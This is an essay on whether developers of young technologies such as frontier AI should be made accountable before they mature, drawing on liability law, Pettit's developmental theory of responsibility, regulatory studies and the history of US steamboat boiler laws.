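# Should developers of young, powerful technologies be held accountable before they can regulate themselves?

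## What it means to hold a young industry accountable

A new technology can become dangerous well before the companies that make it have agreed on how to make it safely. A legislature that notices this can wait, in the hope that the industry will learn enough to write better rules than outsiders could, or it can make the companies answer for harm from the start. Lawmakers have faced this choice over steamboats, nuclear power, nanomaterials, internet platforms and passenger spaceflight, and they did not always choose the same way. They now face it over frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models.

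*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, describes foundation models as general-purpose systems that take a great deal of data and computing power to build and can then run many applications. Frontier models are the most capable of these, and laws in several US states define them as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers of frontier models include Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI in the United States and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent in China, some of which are among the largest companies in the world. The industry is young because its standards are undeveloped. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues found no shared norms on what developers should disclose about their models, and judged that the methods for testing what a model can do lacked the rigour of older fields.

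### Self-regulation

Self-regulation means that a firm or an industry sets its own rules, checks whether anyone breaks them and acts when someone does. The OECD's *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015), a review of consumer-protection schemes, divides the work into the same three tasks. They differ greatly in difficulty. A committee can write a code of conduct in a few months, but checking compliance requires people with access to the factory floor, and punishing a breach requires someone willing to lose a member or a sale over it.

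A single firm can write a safety policy, give an auditor full access and overrule a manager who wants to ship too early, but it cannot bind its competitors. A firm that spends time or money on caution may lose customers to a less careful rival. Its reputation also depends on that rival's conduct, since one bad accident can turn customers and lawmakers against the whole industry.

Only an industry acting together can deal with those problems, but doing so creates new ones. The OECD notes that sponsors can water down rules to win support, overseers can grow too close to the companies they oversee, and free riders can stay outside the scheme, avoiding its costs while still benefiting when it keeps government regulation away. Evidence on how often industries overcome these problems is limited. The OECD drew on 23 case studies, most of which nobody had independently evaluated, and did not set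 out to cover areas where self-regulation had failed. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox studied the American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme and found that opportunism could overcome the influence of even a powerful industry body. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to keep effective without explicit sanctions.

The sanctions may have to come from outside the industry. According to the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, effective programmes discipline their members with the help of campaigning organisations or the threat of government regulation, and the more successful ones often bring in third parties to check compliance. The Regulatory Review's *Two Cheers for Industry Self-Governance* describes how a critical mass of large buyers can also impose a standard on a whole industry, because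 suppliers that cater only to less demanding buyers lose money.

### Accountability and responsibility

Being accountable is different from being responsible, although people often use the two words interchangeably. Being accountable means having to answer for an outcome and bear its consequences, whether or not one deserves blame. Being responsible, in the sense of being fit to be held responsible, means being able to judge what is at stake in a choice and act on that judgment. Only an agent with that ability can properly be blamed or credited.

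A company's ability to act responsibly depends partly on how it is organised. Somebody has to collect and understand the evidence of danger, and their warning has to reach someone who can stop a launch. A young company may have no test that would reveal the danger, or it may have an excellent safety team that nobody in charge listens to. A legislature can quickly make such a company accountable by passing a law, but the law can't by itself make the company able to act responsibly.

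Accountability also covers more than answering for past harm. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling (2018) add a democratic sense of the word, in which innovators answer for the aims that drive their work now, even where nobody could have foreseen its particular effects. They complain that accountability gets little attention from writers on "responsible innovation", a movement in research policy that asks innovators to anticipate effects and involve the public.

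### What the law can demand: one accident, five rules

Suppose a four-year-old company, Norvik, sells a new kind of battery, the size of a shipping container, that keeps apartment blocks running through power cuts. One night a battery catches fire. The smoke injures tenants and the fire ruins two buildings, causing $60 million in harm altogether. Three weeks earlier, a battery in another city had overheated, and Norvik's technicians had swapped a part and told nobody outside the company. Norvik had also considered fitting gas sensors to all its batteries, which would have cost $300,000 and cut the chance of a fire on this scale from 2 percent to half a percent. But no published standard required them, and Norvik left them out.

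**Mandatory reporting** is a legal duty to tell an authority about incidents, risks or products. If the duty covers only accidents, Norvik files a report after the fire, but if it also covers near misses, Norvik must report the overheated battery three weeks earlier, and the authority can warn other buildings. Norvik may owe a fine for failing to report, but a reporting law by itself doesn't compensate the tenants.

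**Negligence** is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The tenants must prove that Norvik fell short of what a reasonable company would have done, and that this caused their injuries. A common way to judge reasonableness is to weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would be expected to prevent. The sensors would have removed a 1.5 percent chance of a $60 million loss. That is an expected loss of $900,000, three times the price of the sensors, so Norvik should have bought them. If it had bought them and the battery had burned anyway, Norvik would owe nothing (assuming it was careful in other respects) and the tenants would bear the loss. In a young industry, nobody has the figures used in this example, and there may be no usual practice to compare Norvik's conduct with.

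Under **strict liability**, Norvik pays even if it took reasonable care. The tenants need only prove that the battery caused the harm, so a court can hold Norvik accountable without deciding whether it was responsible. A company that can pay still has good reason to buy the sensors, because they cut its expected bill by $900,000. It also has a reason to look for precautions no court has heard of, because it will pay for the fires they would have prevented.

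A **liability cap** is a limit on what the company must pay. If a statute sets the limit at $10 million, the tenants or taxpayers bear the other $50 million. Under strict liability with this cap, the sensors save Norvik only 1.5 percent of $10 million, or $150,000. That is half of what they cost, so a company that counts only its own expenses would not install them. Lawmakers can add compulsory insurance or a public fund so that victims still receive their money, but this does not by itself restore the company's incentive to install the sensors.

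**Immunity** bars the claim altogether, or certain kinds of claim. Norvik might still fit the sensors to keep its customers, but it would no longer do so to avoid paying damages.

A company's limited assets can act much like a cap on its liability, even if the legislature sets none. If Norvik owns $18 million and carries no insurance, it cannot pay $60 million whatever a court orders. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause, and liability deters such a company too little. Under strict liability, the sensors now save Norvik $270,000, slightly less than their price. Under negligence, they would be worth buying, because a company that proves it took reasonable care owes nothing. Buying them would remove a 2 percent chance of losing all $18 million, which is worth $360,000. So strict liability does not always give a company a stronger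 incentive to take care than negligence does, at least where a court can tell what reasonable care would have been.

Legislatures can also combine these rules. They can shield a company from lawsuits but require it to report every incident, or hold it fully liable but not require it to disclose anything until a tenant sues.

### Why the timing is in dispute

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the standard account of this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, in 1980. He argued that society can control a technology early on, but does not yet know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling quote him as writing that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". While only a hundred of its batteries are in service, Norvik could change the design in a month, but nobody yet knows which change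 to ask for. By the time a hundred thousand are in service, everyone knows, but factories, jobs and building plans depend on the old design.

Edward Parson (2016), in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, restates the dilemma as a tension between the conditions for knowledge and the conditions for control. He adds that the benefits of an innovation tend to come immediately and go to identifiable people, while its harms tend to come later and be spread across everyone. So by the time the harms are clear, the people who gain from the technology have organised to defend it.

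Parson does not think the dilemma makes control hopeless. A new technology may do harm in a familiar way, as a burning battery does, and regulators who already understand the dangers of smoke can act before they understand the battery. He expects more trouble where the harm comes about in a new way, where the risk depends on how people and governments respond to the technology, or where one name covers a loose set of capabilities. He puts artificial intelligence in the last group, along with nanotechnology and synthetic biology.

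In AI, this problem is called the "evidence dilemma", a phrase Bommasani and colleagues take from an international scientific report on AI safety. Measures based on thin evidence may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared if capabilities and their risks jump suddenly. Bommasani and colleagues recommend policies that produce evidence, such as public disclosure, access for outside researchers and the reporting of harmful events. On this view, a reporting duty is attractive because it adds to knowledge while the technology is still easy to control.

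Collingridge also proposed remedies, though Genus and Stirling find that people who cite his dilemma tend to undervalue most of them. He wanted decision-makers to keep several technical options open, to prefer technologies that still perform when someone has made a mistake, and to stop any one design from becoming too entrenched to replace, so that they would not have to guess right at the start. Many small units leave more room for correction than a few very large ones.

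When waiting is too dangerous, Parson advises accepting some over-control and giving regulators the power to loosen or tighten their rules as they learn. He acknowledges that companies would struggle to challenge decisions made on weak evidence, and that power would move from elected bodies towards technical experts, whom the public finds harder to hold to account.

### Three positions

Some people would wait until an industry matures before holding it accountable. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation in Washington, favours self-regulation that grows out of market forces and opposes self-regulation created to meet government demands. When officials push an industry into it prematurely, the institute argues, nobody compares the costs with the benefits, and the schemes tend to collapse where consumers have little demand for them. Its example is the V-chip, a device for blocking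 television programmes. Another argument for waiting is that people inside an industry usually know the technology better than legislators do and, as the OECD notes, can change a voluntary code faster than a parliament can change a statute. Some critics also suspect that early accountability harms innovation. Genus and Stirling cite two authors who call its effects "traumatic" and "infantilising". However, the OECD also reports that industries have frequently set up their schemes because they feared regulation, and a legislature that promises to leave an industry alone removes that motive.

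Others would hold the industry accountable now to help it mature. They draw on the philosopher Philip Pettit's argument that treating people as responsible before they are fully fit for it can help make them so, as parents do with teenagers. They expect that if Norvik has to explain its fires, it will hire people who can explain them, keep the records those people need and eventually start asking the questions before anyone demands an answer. They could be wrong. Norvik might hire lawyers instead of engineers, and get better at writing reports without learning why its fires happen.

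A third group would hold the industry accountable now, even if doing so never made Norvik a better judge of danger. The threat of paying damages discourages carelessness, injured people need compensation, and the public and other companies can learn from reports what went wrong. Accountability achieves these things only if Norvik has something to lose, courts can trace the harm to the battery, and somebody reads the reports.

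The last two positions can be hard to tell apart in the short run, since both imply that Norvik will fit the sensors once it faces a large enough bill. If lawsuits later become unlikely, Norvik's care should slacken if accountability has only deterred it, but some should remain if accountability has changed how the company makes decisions. The two positions can also support different laws. If strict liability bankrupts Norvik after the fire and the tenants recover $18 million, someone who cares about deterrence and compensation can count that as a partial success, and may want compulsory insurance to cover the rest. Someone who wanted Norvik to learn from the fire would not get that result, because the company would be gone.

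## The argument that holding an agent responsible can make it responsible

On 6 March 1987 the Herald of Free Enterprise, an English Channel ferry, sank, and nearly two hundred people drowned. The official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company that ran the ferry, but the courts could not identify any individual whose fault was serious enough to match the harm. Philip Pettit opens "Responsibility Incorporated" (2007) with this case, and he spends most of the article arguing that the company could be fully responsible for the deaths even if everyone in it had some excuse.

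The developmental argument takes up only a few paragraphs near the article's beginning and end. It concerns agents that are not yet fit to be held responsible, so it depends on what Pettit thinks makes an agent fit.

### What makes an agent fit to be held responsible

Pettit gives three conditions, which he adapts from the conditions that some Christian catechisms set for a serious sin.

- **Value relevance:** the agent makes its own decisions and faces a choice that matters morally.
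- **Value judgment:** it can grasp what is at stake, and can get hold of the facts it needs to tell better options from worse ones.
- **Value sensitivity:** the agent has enough control over what it does to act on that judgment.

Norvik, the battery company from the previous section, made a choice with value relevance when it decided against gas sensors, because a fire could injure people. It met the condition of value judgment if it had, or could have obtained, evidence of the danger. It met the condition of value sensitivity if a warning from its engineers could have changed what it shipped.

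Pettit argues that an agent must meet all three conditions to be fit to be held responsible, and he assumes that meeting them is enough. Judgment and control both come in degrees, so an agent can have a partial excuse. He accepts that no sharp line separates fit agents from unfit ones, even among adults.

Being accountable takes much less. Pettit's example is a parent who must answer for a seventeen-year-old's behavior, even if the parent did nothing wrong and wasn't there. Tinnevelt's *Collective Responsibility, National Peoples, and the International Order* (2009) makes a similar point with an idea from the political philosopher David Miller. We can charge a loss to the person who caused it, even if it was an accident and the person had taken precautions, but blaming that person requires more.

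So a legislature can make Norvik report an overheated battery, or pay for a fire, without first showing that Norvik was able to judge the risk. Norvik's immaturity may be a reason not to blame it, but excusing it from reporting or paying requires a further reason, for example that the bill would destroy a useful industry.

### How blame could teach

Pettit distinguishes two ways of using praise, blame and penalties to change conduct. Deterrent regulation attaches rewards or penalties to an agent's choices. Developmental regulation tries to give the agent abilities it does not yet have.

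His examples of developmental regulation come from family life. Parents let their teenage son host a party but tell him that they will hold him responsible for any damage his friends do. Or they let their daughter stay out late and hold her responsible for catching the last bus. The parents know they can't yet rely on either child to manage this, but they hold the children responsible because doing so may help them become more aware of what they are doing and better at controlling it.

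In a later reply to critics, Pettit explained how this is supposed to work. By treating the son as fit to be held responsible, his parents credit him with an ability he is pleased to have others see in him. They also make clear that he may face a penalty, or lose that standing, if he lets them down. This gives him two reasons to make an extra effort, such as keeping an eye on the friend who has drunk too much. If he makes that effort often enough, it becomes a skill.

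The parents may also threaten to stop his allowance, so the same weekend can involve both kinds of regulation. But only the developmental kind should still affect him a year later, when he notices trouble starting at someone else's house and deals with it even though no one has threatened him.

Bernard Williams (1989), in *Internal Reasons and the Obscurity of Blame*, helps explain why blame might have this effect. He thinks that people have a reason to do something only if it connects with something they already care about. If a man doesn't care about his wife's feelings, it is unclear what we are doing when we tell him he had a reason to be kinder. Williams suggests that we speak as though he already had the reason. If he wants the respect of the people who blame him, their blame may then give him one. Williams calls this kind of blame "proleptic", meaning that it treats something as true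 in advance.

Victoria McGeer (2019), in *Scaffolding Agency*, argues that adults need this kind of support too. On her account, people stay sensitive to moral reasons partly because others keep expecting it of them and respond when they fall short. Blaming someone invites them to apologise, explain or dispute the charge. Blame that treats them as hopeless gives up on that exchange, so it shouldn't be expected to teach them anything.

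It is uncertain how much of this applies to companies. Williams's mechanism works only on someone who cares what the person blaming them thinks. A company may want a regulator's good opinion only while it is useful. But its employees usually care what others think of them, and some can change how the company makes decisions.

### A company is an agent, but an industry usually is not

For Pettit, an agent is anything that forms goals and beliefs about its surroundings and acts on those beliefs to achieve its goals. Even a small robot that rolls around a table and stands fallen cylinders upright would qualify. A company meets this definition through its constitution, by which Pettit means any arrangement that gives members their parts in forming the company's views and carrying out its plans.

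A sceptic could reply that "Norvik believes" is only shorthand for "most people at Norvik believe". Pettit answers with a puzzle about voting. Suppose Norvik's three directors agree that the company should recall its batteries if and only if a fault is dangerous, affects every battery and would be fixed by a recall.

| | Dangerous? | In every battery? | Would a recall cure it? | Recall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
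| Director A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the directors vote on every question, the board accepts all three grounds for a recall and then rejects the recall. To be consistent, the board could let its answers on the three grounds decide the recall. Norvik would then recall the batteries even though no director thinks it should. Christian List and Pettit proved in 2002 that, roughly, no voting rule that treats members equally and settles each question from the votes on that question alone can guarantee consistent answers to connected questions. A group that wants to be consistent must sometimes hold views that its members do not, and Pettit concludes that such a group is an agent in its own right.

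He thinks companies can also meet the other conditions. Members can put a question about right and wrong on the agenda and decide it by a vote or some other procedure. The company can then assign someone to carry out the decision and someone else to step in if that person fails.

Many philosophers disagree with Pettit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* traces the dispute to a deeper one about whether facts about individuals can explain everything that groups do. But if Pettit is right, Norvik is already an agent, and in many matters it is fit to be held responsible in the ordinary way. The developmental argument then applies to it only where its abilities fall short, for instance because it has no procedure for passing warnings from technicians to managers.

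Blaming the company as a whole may prompt someone to create that procedure. Pettit suggests that such blame gives shareholders a reason to put checks on the board and managers. He cites Brent Fisse and John Braithwaite's *Corporations, Crime, and Accountability* (1993), which proposes that courts first require a company to investigate itself, discipline those at fault and repair its procedures. If the company failed to do so, the courts would punish it severely.

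An industry is different. The makers of large batteries have no common board or budget, and none of them can order a recall of every battery. Pettit comes closest to this case at the end of his article, where he discusses nations and churches. He calls them "embryonic" group agents because a government or a body of bishops acts in their name but ordinary members do not control it. If others hold the whole nation responsible for what its government did, citizens have a reason to keep the government in check.

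Pettit then extends the argument to groups that are hardly agents at all. For example, teachers tell a group of pupils that they will all be held responsible for any bullying among them, and the public holds a loose professional association accountable for the misconduct of any member. These groups do not meet the conditions of fitness, but Pettit thinks blame may prompt them to "incorporate and organize against the condemned behavior".

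An industry of competing companies resembles the loose professional association. If customers and lawmakers blame "the battery industry" for Norvik's fire, companies that have never had a fire have a reason to care how Norvik builds its batteries. They might set up a body to inspect one another, as American nuclear operators did after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The developmental argument therefore has more to add about industries than about single companies, because an industry must first create something that can judge and act, while a company like Norvik can already do both and needs to get better at them.

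Blame might also lead the companies to form a trade association that hires lobbyists and disputes every accusation. Pettit claims only that blame may prompt a group to organise against the misconduct.

### Objections

#### It makes no practical difference

The business ethicist John Hasnas thinks the debate about corporate moral responsibility is close to pointless. In *Reflections on Corporate Moral Responsibility and the Problem Solving Technique of Alexander the Great* (2012), he compares a world in which companies can bear moral responsibility with one in which they can't. The one difference he finds is that the state may punish companies as criminals only if they can bear moral responsibility.

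The other ways of holding a company to account are available whether or not it can literally deserve blame. The makers of dangerous products have to compensate the people they injure even if the makers are blameless, and employers have to pay for harm done by their employees. Courts can award extra damages to change a company's conduct, and regulators can bind every company in a market. The public can also denounce BP for reckless drilling. Hasnas considers such talk useful shorthand for a complicated statement about many people, and he thinks it puts pressure on BP either way.

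In *The Phantom Menace of the Responsibility Deficit* (2017), Hasnas grants for the sake of argument that companies can bear moral responsibility. He still thinks nobody should assign it to them, because doing so achieves nothing useful that other means cannot and conflicts with the values of a liberal society. Richard Godden, a lawyer who reviewed the collection containing that essay for the British research centre CEME, thinks Hasnas concedes too much. Criminal law doesn't always require moral responsibility. Many motoring offences, for example, need no proof of fault.

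This is a good reason for lawmakers not to wait until philosophers agree on whether Norvik has a mind. It weakens the developmental argument less, because Pettit never says that an agent must deserve blame before it can learn from it. The parents treat their son as if he were fit to be held responsible, knowing that he is not. Hasnas accepts that public censure can push companies to change. The remaining disagreement is about whether blaming Norvik would make it any better at judging danger than giving it the same bill without blame, which is an empirical question.

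#### It is unfair

The son may have done his best at the party. If he wasn't yet able to control his friends, it seems unfair to blame him for the broken window. Pettit replies that we should extend the practice of holding people responsible as far as its consequences justify, and that blaming an agent who isn't ready for responsibility may be the best way to make them ready. That explains why the blame could be useful, but leaves open whether the son can fairly complain about it.

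A company has a weaker complaint than the son. Garrath Williams (2018) notes in *Regulation Enables* that no company has to enter a particular line of business. Norvik chose to sell large batteries to apartment blocks, and the tenants who breathed the smoke had much less choice.

The people inside a company may have a stronger complaint. After the American energy company Enron collapsed, prosecutors indicted its accounting firm, Andersen, which then collapsed too. In the 2017 collection, David Rönnegard and Manuel Velasquez point out that tens of thousands of partners and employees suffered for what a few individuals had done. Waheed Hussain and Joakim Sandberg reply in the same collection that a penalty can give people an incentive to supervise one another. Godden accepts this in his review for CEME, but adds that the penalty should then fall only on people who have the power to supervise,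 which many shareholders and employees don't have.

Blaming an industry raises the same problem between companies. Norvik's most careful rival loses customers because Norvik's battery burned. That loss could be useful if the rival can influence how Norvik behaves, such as by making inspection a condition of joining an industry body that customers trust. Otherwise, the rival loses business because of Norvik's carelessness and learns nothing from it.

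Tinnevelt adds that holding an agent responsible too early may backfire. It makes sense to hold an adolescent responsible for younger siblings, but not a small child, who may become less willing to look after them if something goes wrong. Whether it makes sense also depends on what the child is held responsible for. Holding a three-year-old responsible for wet trousers might help with toilet training, but holding the same child responsible for being unable to read would be senseless. Tinnevelt concludes that there must be a threshold below which developmental blame does not work, and that Pettit should not extend it to groups that are not even embryonic agents.

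Tinnevelt is right that there must be a threshold, but his examples suggest that it depends on the task as well as the agent. Battery companies that could not yet agree on a safe design could still count and report their fires. They might learn from being blamed for failing to report, but probably not from being blamed for failing to foresee how a new material behaves after fifteen years. Even then, there could be good reasons to make them pay for the damage.

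#### The state may shed its own duties

Pettit calls the parents' practice "responsibilization", a word he takes from the sociologist David Garland. Garland uses it for a strategy in which governments press businesses and householders to do more of the work of preventing crime. Ronen Shamir makes a similar criticism of corporate ethics in *The Age of Responsibilization* (2008). He argues that as companies take on moral duties that used to belong to public authorities, those duties become one more business consideration. A legislature could announce that the battery industry is now responsible for its own safety and then dismiss the inspectors.

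That would be a misuse of the parents' example, because the parents come home after the party and check the carpet. Somebody has to check because, as Garrath Williams explains, a culprit can often escape the penalty, pass it on to others, retaliate or hide its next offence unless the accuser is much more powerful. He also argues that the less responsible an agent is, the less able it is to see what its duties are, so others have to define them. If he is right, a young industry needs more attention from the state than a mature one. Lawmakers may still find it convenient to hand over the responsibility without watching how the industry uses it, and Pettit's argument includes no safeguard against this.

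#### Companies can make themselves less fit

If an agent is responsible only to the extent that it can judge and act well, bad agents get an excuse. Garrath Williams describes a company with second-rate executives, shareholders who want quick profits, and weak regulators. It does wrong repeatedly and seems unable to do better, so on this view it is less responsible than a well-run company that makes the same mistake once. Norvik could take advantage of this by dissolving its safety team, so that nobody would write the memo that a court might later read.

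Under Pettit's conditions, value judgment requires access to evidence, so a company that could easily have found out about a danger is not excused because it chose not to look. Norvik could also be fit to be held responsible for choosing to dissolve the team, even if it was less fit afterwards. Strict liability avoids the question, since Norvik pays for the fire whatever it knew. A reporting law may be easier to evade. If it covers only dangers a company has discovered, the company benefits from discovering fewer, so lawmakers would have to require companies to look for dangers as well as report them.

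### Evidence from nursing homes and day-care centres

Some of the most relevant evidence comes from Australian nursing homes. From 1987, the federal government sent teams to judge homes against 31 broad standards for residents' care and quality of life. In *Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards* (1994), the criminologists Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite compared how well homes complied at one inspection and at the next, to see whether the inspectors' outlook made a difference.

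Some inspectors favoured a reintegrative style, in which they openly disapproved of poor care but treated the managers as people who could put it right. Others favoured a stigmatizing style, treating the managers as bad people. A more tolerant group preferred to be understanding and expressed little disapproval. Makkai and Braithwaite compared 129 homes and found that compliance improved by 39 percent after visits from reintegrative teams and fell by 39 percent after visits from stigmatizing ones. The tolerant teams also got worse results than the reintegrative teams, so friendliness alone does not seem to explain the improvement.

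In *Trust and Compliance* (1994), the two researchers also reported that homes tended to do better at the next inspection if their managers felt the inspectors had treated them as trustworthy. Fear of punishment seemed to matter less. In an earlier analysis of interviews with the managers of 410 homes, the researchers had found little support for the idea that managers complied because they expected heavy penalties.

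These results fit what McGeer would predict, since the managers who improved had met with both disapproval and confidence that they could do better. But nobody assigned inspection teams to homes at random, and the scores came from inspectors' own ratings. Braithwaite was also testing his own theory. Even if the inspectors' style caused the improvement, the managers might simply have tried harder while they expected another visit. To show that the managers had become better at running a home, the researchers would have needed to check whether the improvement lasted after inspections stopped.

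The other study shows how a penalty can weaken a sense of obligation. In *A Fine Is a Price*, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for twenty weeks. When parents arrived after closing time, a teacher had to stay with their children. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $3, for parents who came more than ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing.

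Lateness rose at the six centres and settled at about twice its earlier level. The centres dropped the fine at the start of the seventeenth week, but lateness stayed high until the study ended. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had begun to see the teacher's extra time as something they could buy. Another of their explanations is that the small fine reassured parents, who had been unsure of the consequences, that nothing worse would happen to them.

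The study covered only ten centres in one city, so it doesn't show that fines fail in general. A fine of $300 would surely have made most parents arrive on time. The late parents were also individuals who owed a favour to a teacher they knew, but companies may treat penalties in a similar way. Garrath Williams observes that many companies seem to regard fines as a cost of doing business, although he does not measure how many. If Norvik knows that each unreported fault will cost it $5,000, it may decide to pay rather than report the faults.

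Neither study examined a young technology industry. Nursing homes did familiar work, and inspectors could recognise a neglected resident. Parents already knew how to arrive on time. So the studies can suggest how an agent might respond to blame or a fine, but not whether either would help an industry learn to do something nobody yet knows how to do.

### Five conditions for the developmental argument

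Pettit's example of the party suggests five conditions under which holding an agent responsible will help to make it responsible. These conditions are an interpretation of the example, as Pettit does not list any himself. If an industry fails to meet one of them, deterrence or the need to compensate victims may still justify holding it accountable.

The agent being held responsible must be able to organise. The son can lock the study, ask a friend to watch the door and send people home, none of which an infant could do. A company usually has managers who can make similar arrangements, but an industry may consist of hundreds of companies that barely know of one another. Someone among them must be able to set up a common body and give it some power over the companies that would rather ignore it.

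**The demand must be definite.** The daughter has to catch the last bus, and she can tell from her watch whether she is about to miss it. If her parents had only told her to be sensible, they could all have argued afterwards about what that meant. "Report every battery that overheats within three days" is definite in a way that "act responsibly" is not. The demand must also be something the agent could learn to meet, as Tinnevelt's example of the three-year-old shows.

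Holding an agent responsible teaches it more easily when its failures are visible. The parents will see the broken window when they get home. They would find it harder to teach their son anything if the damage appeared ten years later, or if he could hide it behind a curtain. Some industries cause harm that takes years to appear or that nobody can trace to a particular product. In others, only the company that made the mistake knows about it.

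**Someone must be able to act on them.** The parents decide whether there will be another party, and they can notice that this one went better than the last and give their son more freedom. A regulator needs similar power over companies, and staff who understand what they are inspecting. The way they respond also matters. The reintegrative inspectors told managers that the care was bad and expected them to improve it, while the day-care centres added 10 shekels to the bill.

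**Failures that can be survived.** The parents let their son host a party because the worst likely result is a ruined carpet. They would not teach him to drive by letting him drive a busload of strangers over a mountain pass. A company that goes bankrupt after its first accident cannot use what it has learned, although its competitors might. The people it harms matter even more, since they didn't agree to be put at risk so that it could learn. If a single failure could kill thousands of them, a legislature cannot rely on the industry to learn from its failures and needs some way to prevent the first one.

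## Steamboats: liability first, inspection later

When a steamboat's boiler burst, people along the river heard it, so the owner could not hide it. In that respect, steamboats fit the developmental argument well. But for decades nobody could say with confidence why boilers burst, so it was hard to say what an owner should have done differently.

Over three decades, 185 steamboats blew up on the Mississippi, the Ohio and the other "western rivers", against 45 in the rest of the country, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, describe the usual western engine, which ran on high-pressure steam from a row of up to seven boilers. Each boiler was an iron cylinder about 32 feet long, with a fire at one end and two flues that carried the hot gases through the water inside. The design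 suited a region with plenty of fuel but little money or skilled labour. Some of the engineers who tended the boilers had trained for only three months.

The boilers were in most danger when the boat was stopped. The main drive shaft powered the pumps that fed them water, so the pumps stopped whenever the boat did. Crews kept the fires burning at landings because raising steam again took valuable time. As the water level fell, the fire heated and weakened the exposed metal. Boatmen knew that low water and explosions went together, but not why.

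### Experiments in a quarry

In 1830 the Helen McGregor exploded near Memphis and killed about 60 people. Congress was not ready to pass a law. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), a Harvard student paper on the steamboat laws, lists the obstacles: owners objected, nobody agreed on what caused explosions, and many members doubted that Congress could interfere with private property. But the House asked the Treasury to investigate, and the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science, to run experiments. Historians usually count this as the first federal grant for scientific research.

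Between 1831 and 1836 a team under Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, tested boilers and deliberately blew some up in a quarry outside Philadelphia. The team disproved a popular theory that water broke down inside a hot boiler into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen then exploded. They also showed that a steady load on weak metal could burst a boiler without any sudden rise in pressure.

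The team's most practical finding was that pumping water into an overheated boiler lowered the pressure, and that adding more lowered it further. Many people had believed that the water would flash into steam and burst the boiler. An engineer who believed this had a reason to hesitate just when his boiler was running low on water.

Few engineers heard about this. The Institute printed the report in its journal and made only 500 separate copies. Langlois and colleagues think that popular understanding changed around 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents issued 10,000 copies of a new report with long extracts from the old one.

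### The Act of 1838

In April 1838 the Moselle exploded near Cincinnati, killing 151 people. That July, Congress passed *An act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*, the first federal safety regulation.

From October 1838 a steamboat needed a new licence, and to keep it the owner had to have the boilers inspected every six months. A federal judge appointed inspectors when an owner applied, and the owner paid each inspector $5 a visit. The inspector certified whether, in his opinion, the boilers were "sound and fit for use", but the Act set no test for deciding this.

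The law was more demanding about what happened after an explosion. If someone sued the owner, the burst boiler counted as prima facie evidence of negligence, meaning that it proved negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. An owner who proved he had been careful owed nothing, so the rule was not strict liability. The U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule rigorously in *Steamboat New World v. King*, requiring the owners to prove that there was no negligence and finding that the facts did not prove it.

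The Act also made it manslaughter for a captain, engineer, pilot or other crew member to cause a death through misconduct, negligence or inattention. The sentence could be ten years of hard labour. McCaleb, a federal judge in Louisiana, explained in his *Charge to Grand Jury* (1846) that the crew member's motive or intent did not matter. But the penalty applied to people who worked beside the boiler and already had a strong reason to prevent an explosion. Owners did not face it unless they also worked on the boat.

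Congress wrote one rule about the dangerous minutes at a landing. Whenever the boat stopped, the crew had to open the safety valve to keep the steam pressure down, or pay $200. But opening the valve didn't add water to the boiler. A bill that failed in 1832 would have dealt with the water supply.

### Why the owners did not police themselves

Owners had little to fear from the inspectors, who were paid only by the people whose boats they inspected. Nothing in the Act stopped an owner refused by one inspector from trying another. Langlois and colleagues describe many inspections as perfunctory and some as fraudulent. They add that even a thorough inspector could learn almost nothing about a boiler's strength by looking at it.

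Lawsuits might have made up for this, since the law now favoured the victims, but few victims sued. Langlois and colleagues put this down partly to attitudes towards lawsuits at the time and partly to the owners' poverty. Merchants, boat builders and others typically owned a boat in partnership, and it was often a large part of their wealth, so an explosion often left them judgment-proof, or too poor to pay damages. It was also hard for the victims to act together, since they were strangers who had boarded at different landings. When two flues collapsed on the Edward Bates in 1848, most of the dead and scalded were crew or passengers with the cheapest tickets, who travelled on deck.

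No official had a duty to take up their case. The Papers of Abraham Lincoln reproduce one bill to tighten the Act. It would have required the nearest customs collector to report every explosion to the district attorney, and the district attorney to prosecute.

Competition discouraged caution. *Steamboat Racing and Boiler Explosions*, a popular history, describes captains speeding up to reach the next landing before a rival and take the waiting passengers and freight. Langlois and colleagues doubt that racing caused as many explosions as legend has it. The ordinary pressure to leave a landing quickly probably mattered more, because most boilers burst at landings. An owner who told his crew to let the fires die down would have lost time at every stop to competitors who kept theirs hot.

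Owners could not easily solve the problem by hiring good engineers either, because they were scarce. In 1844 a member of the U.S. Congress introduced a bill to set qualifications for engineers on high-pressure boats, but Congress did not require licences until 1852.

### The Act of 1852

The second law, which the U.S. Congress passed in August 1852, replaced the inspector's opinion with a measurement. Once a year, inspectors had to fill each boiler with water and raise the pressure to one and a half times the boiler's working pressure. For a new high-pressure boiler of standard size and good iron, that meant a test at 165 pounds per square inch and a working limit of 110. A weak boiler could now fail during a test at the wharf, with cold water in it and no passengers nearby.

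The Act also addressed the cause of the explosions at landings. Boats needed pumps that could feed the boilers "whether such vessel is in motion or not", and the water had to stand at least four inches above the flues. Manufacturers had to stamp boiler plates with their name and the quality of the iron. Inspectors could put one safety valve beyond the crew's reach, because crews sometimes weighted the valves to get more pressure. Anyone who weighted a valve now faced a $200 penalty and up to eighteen months in prison.

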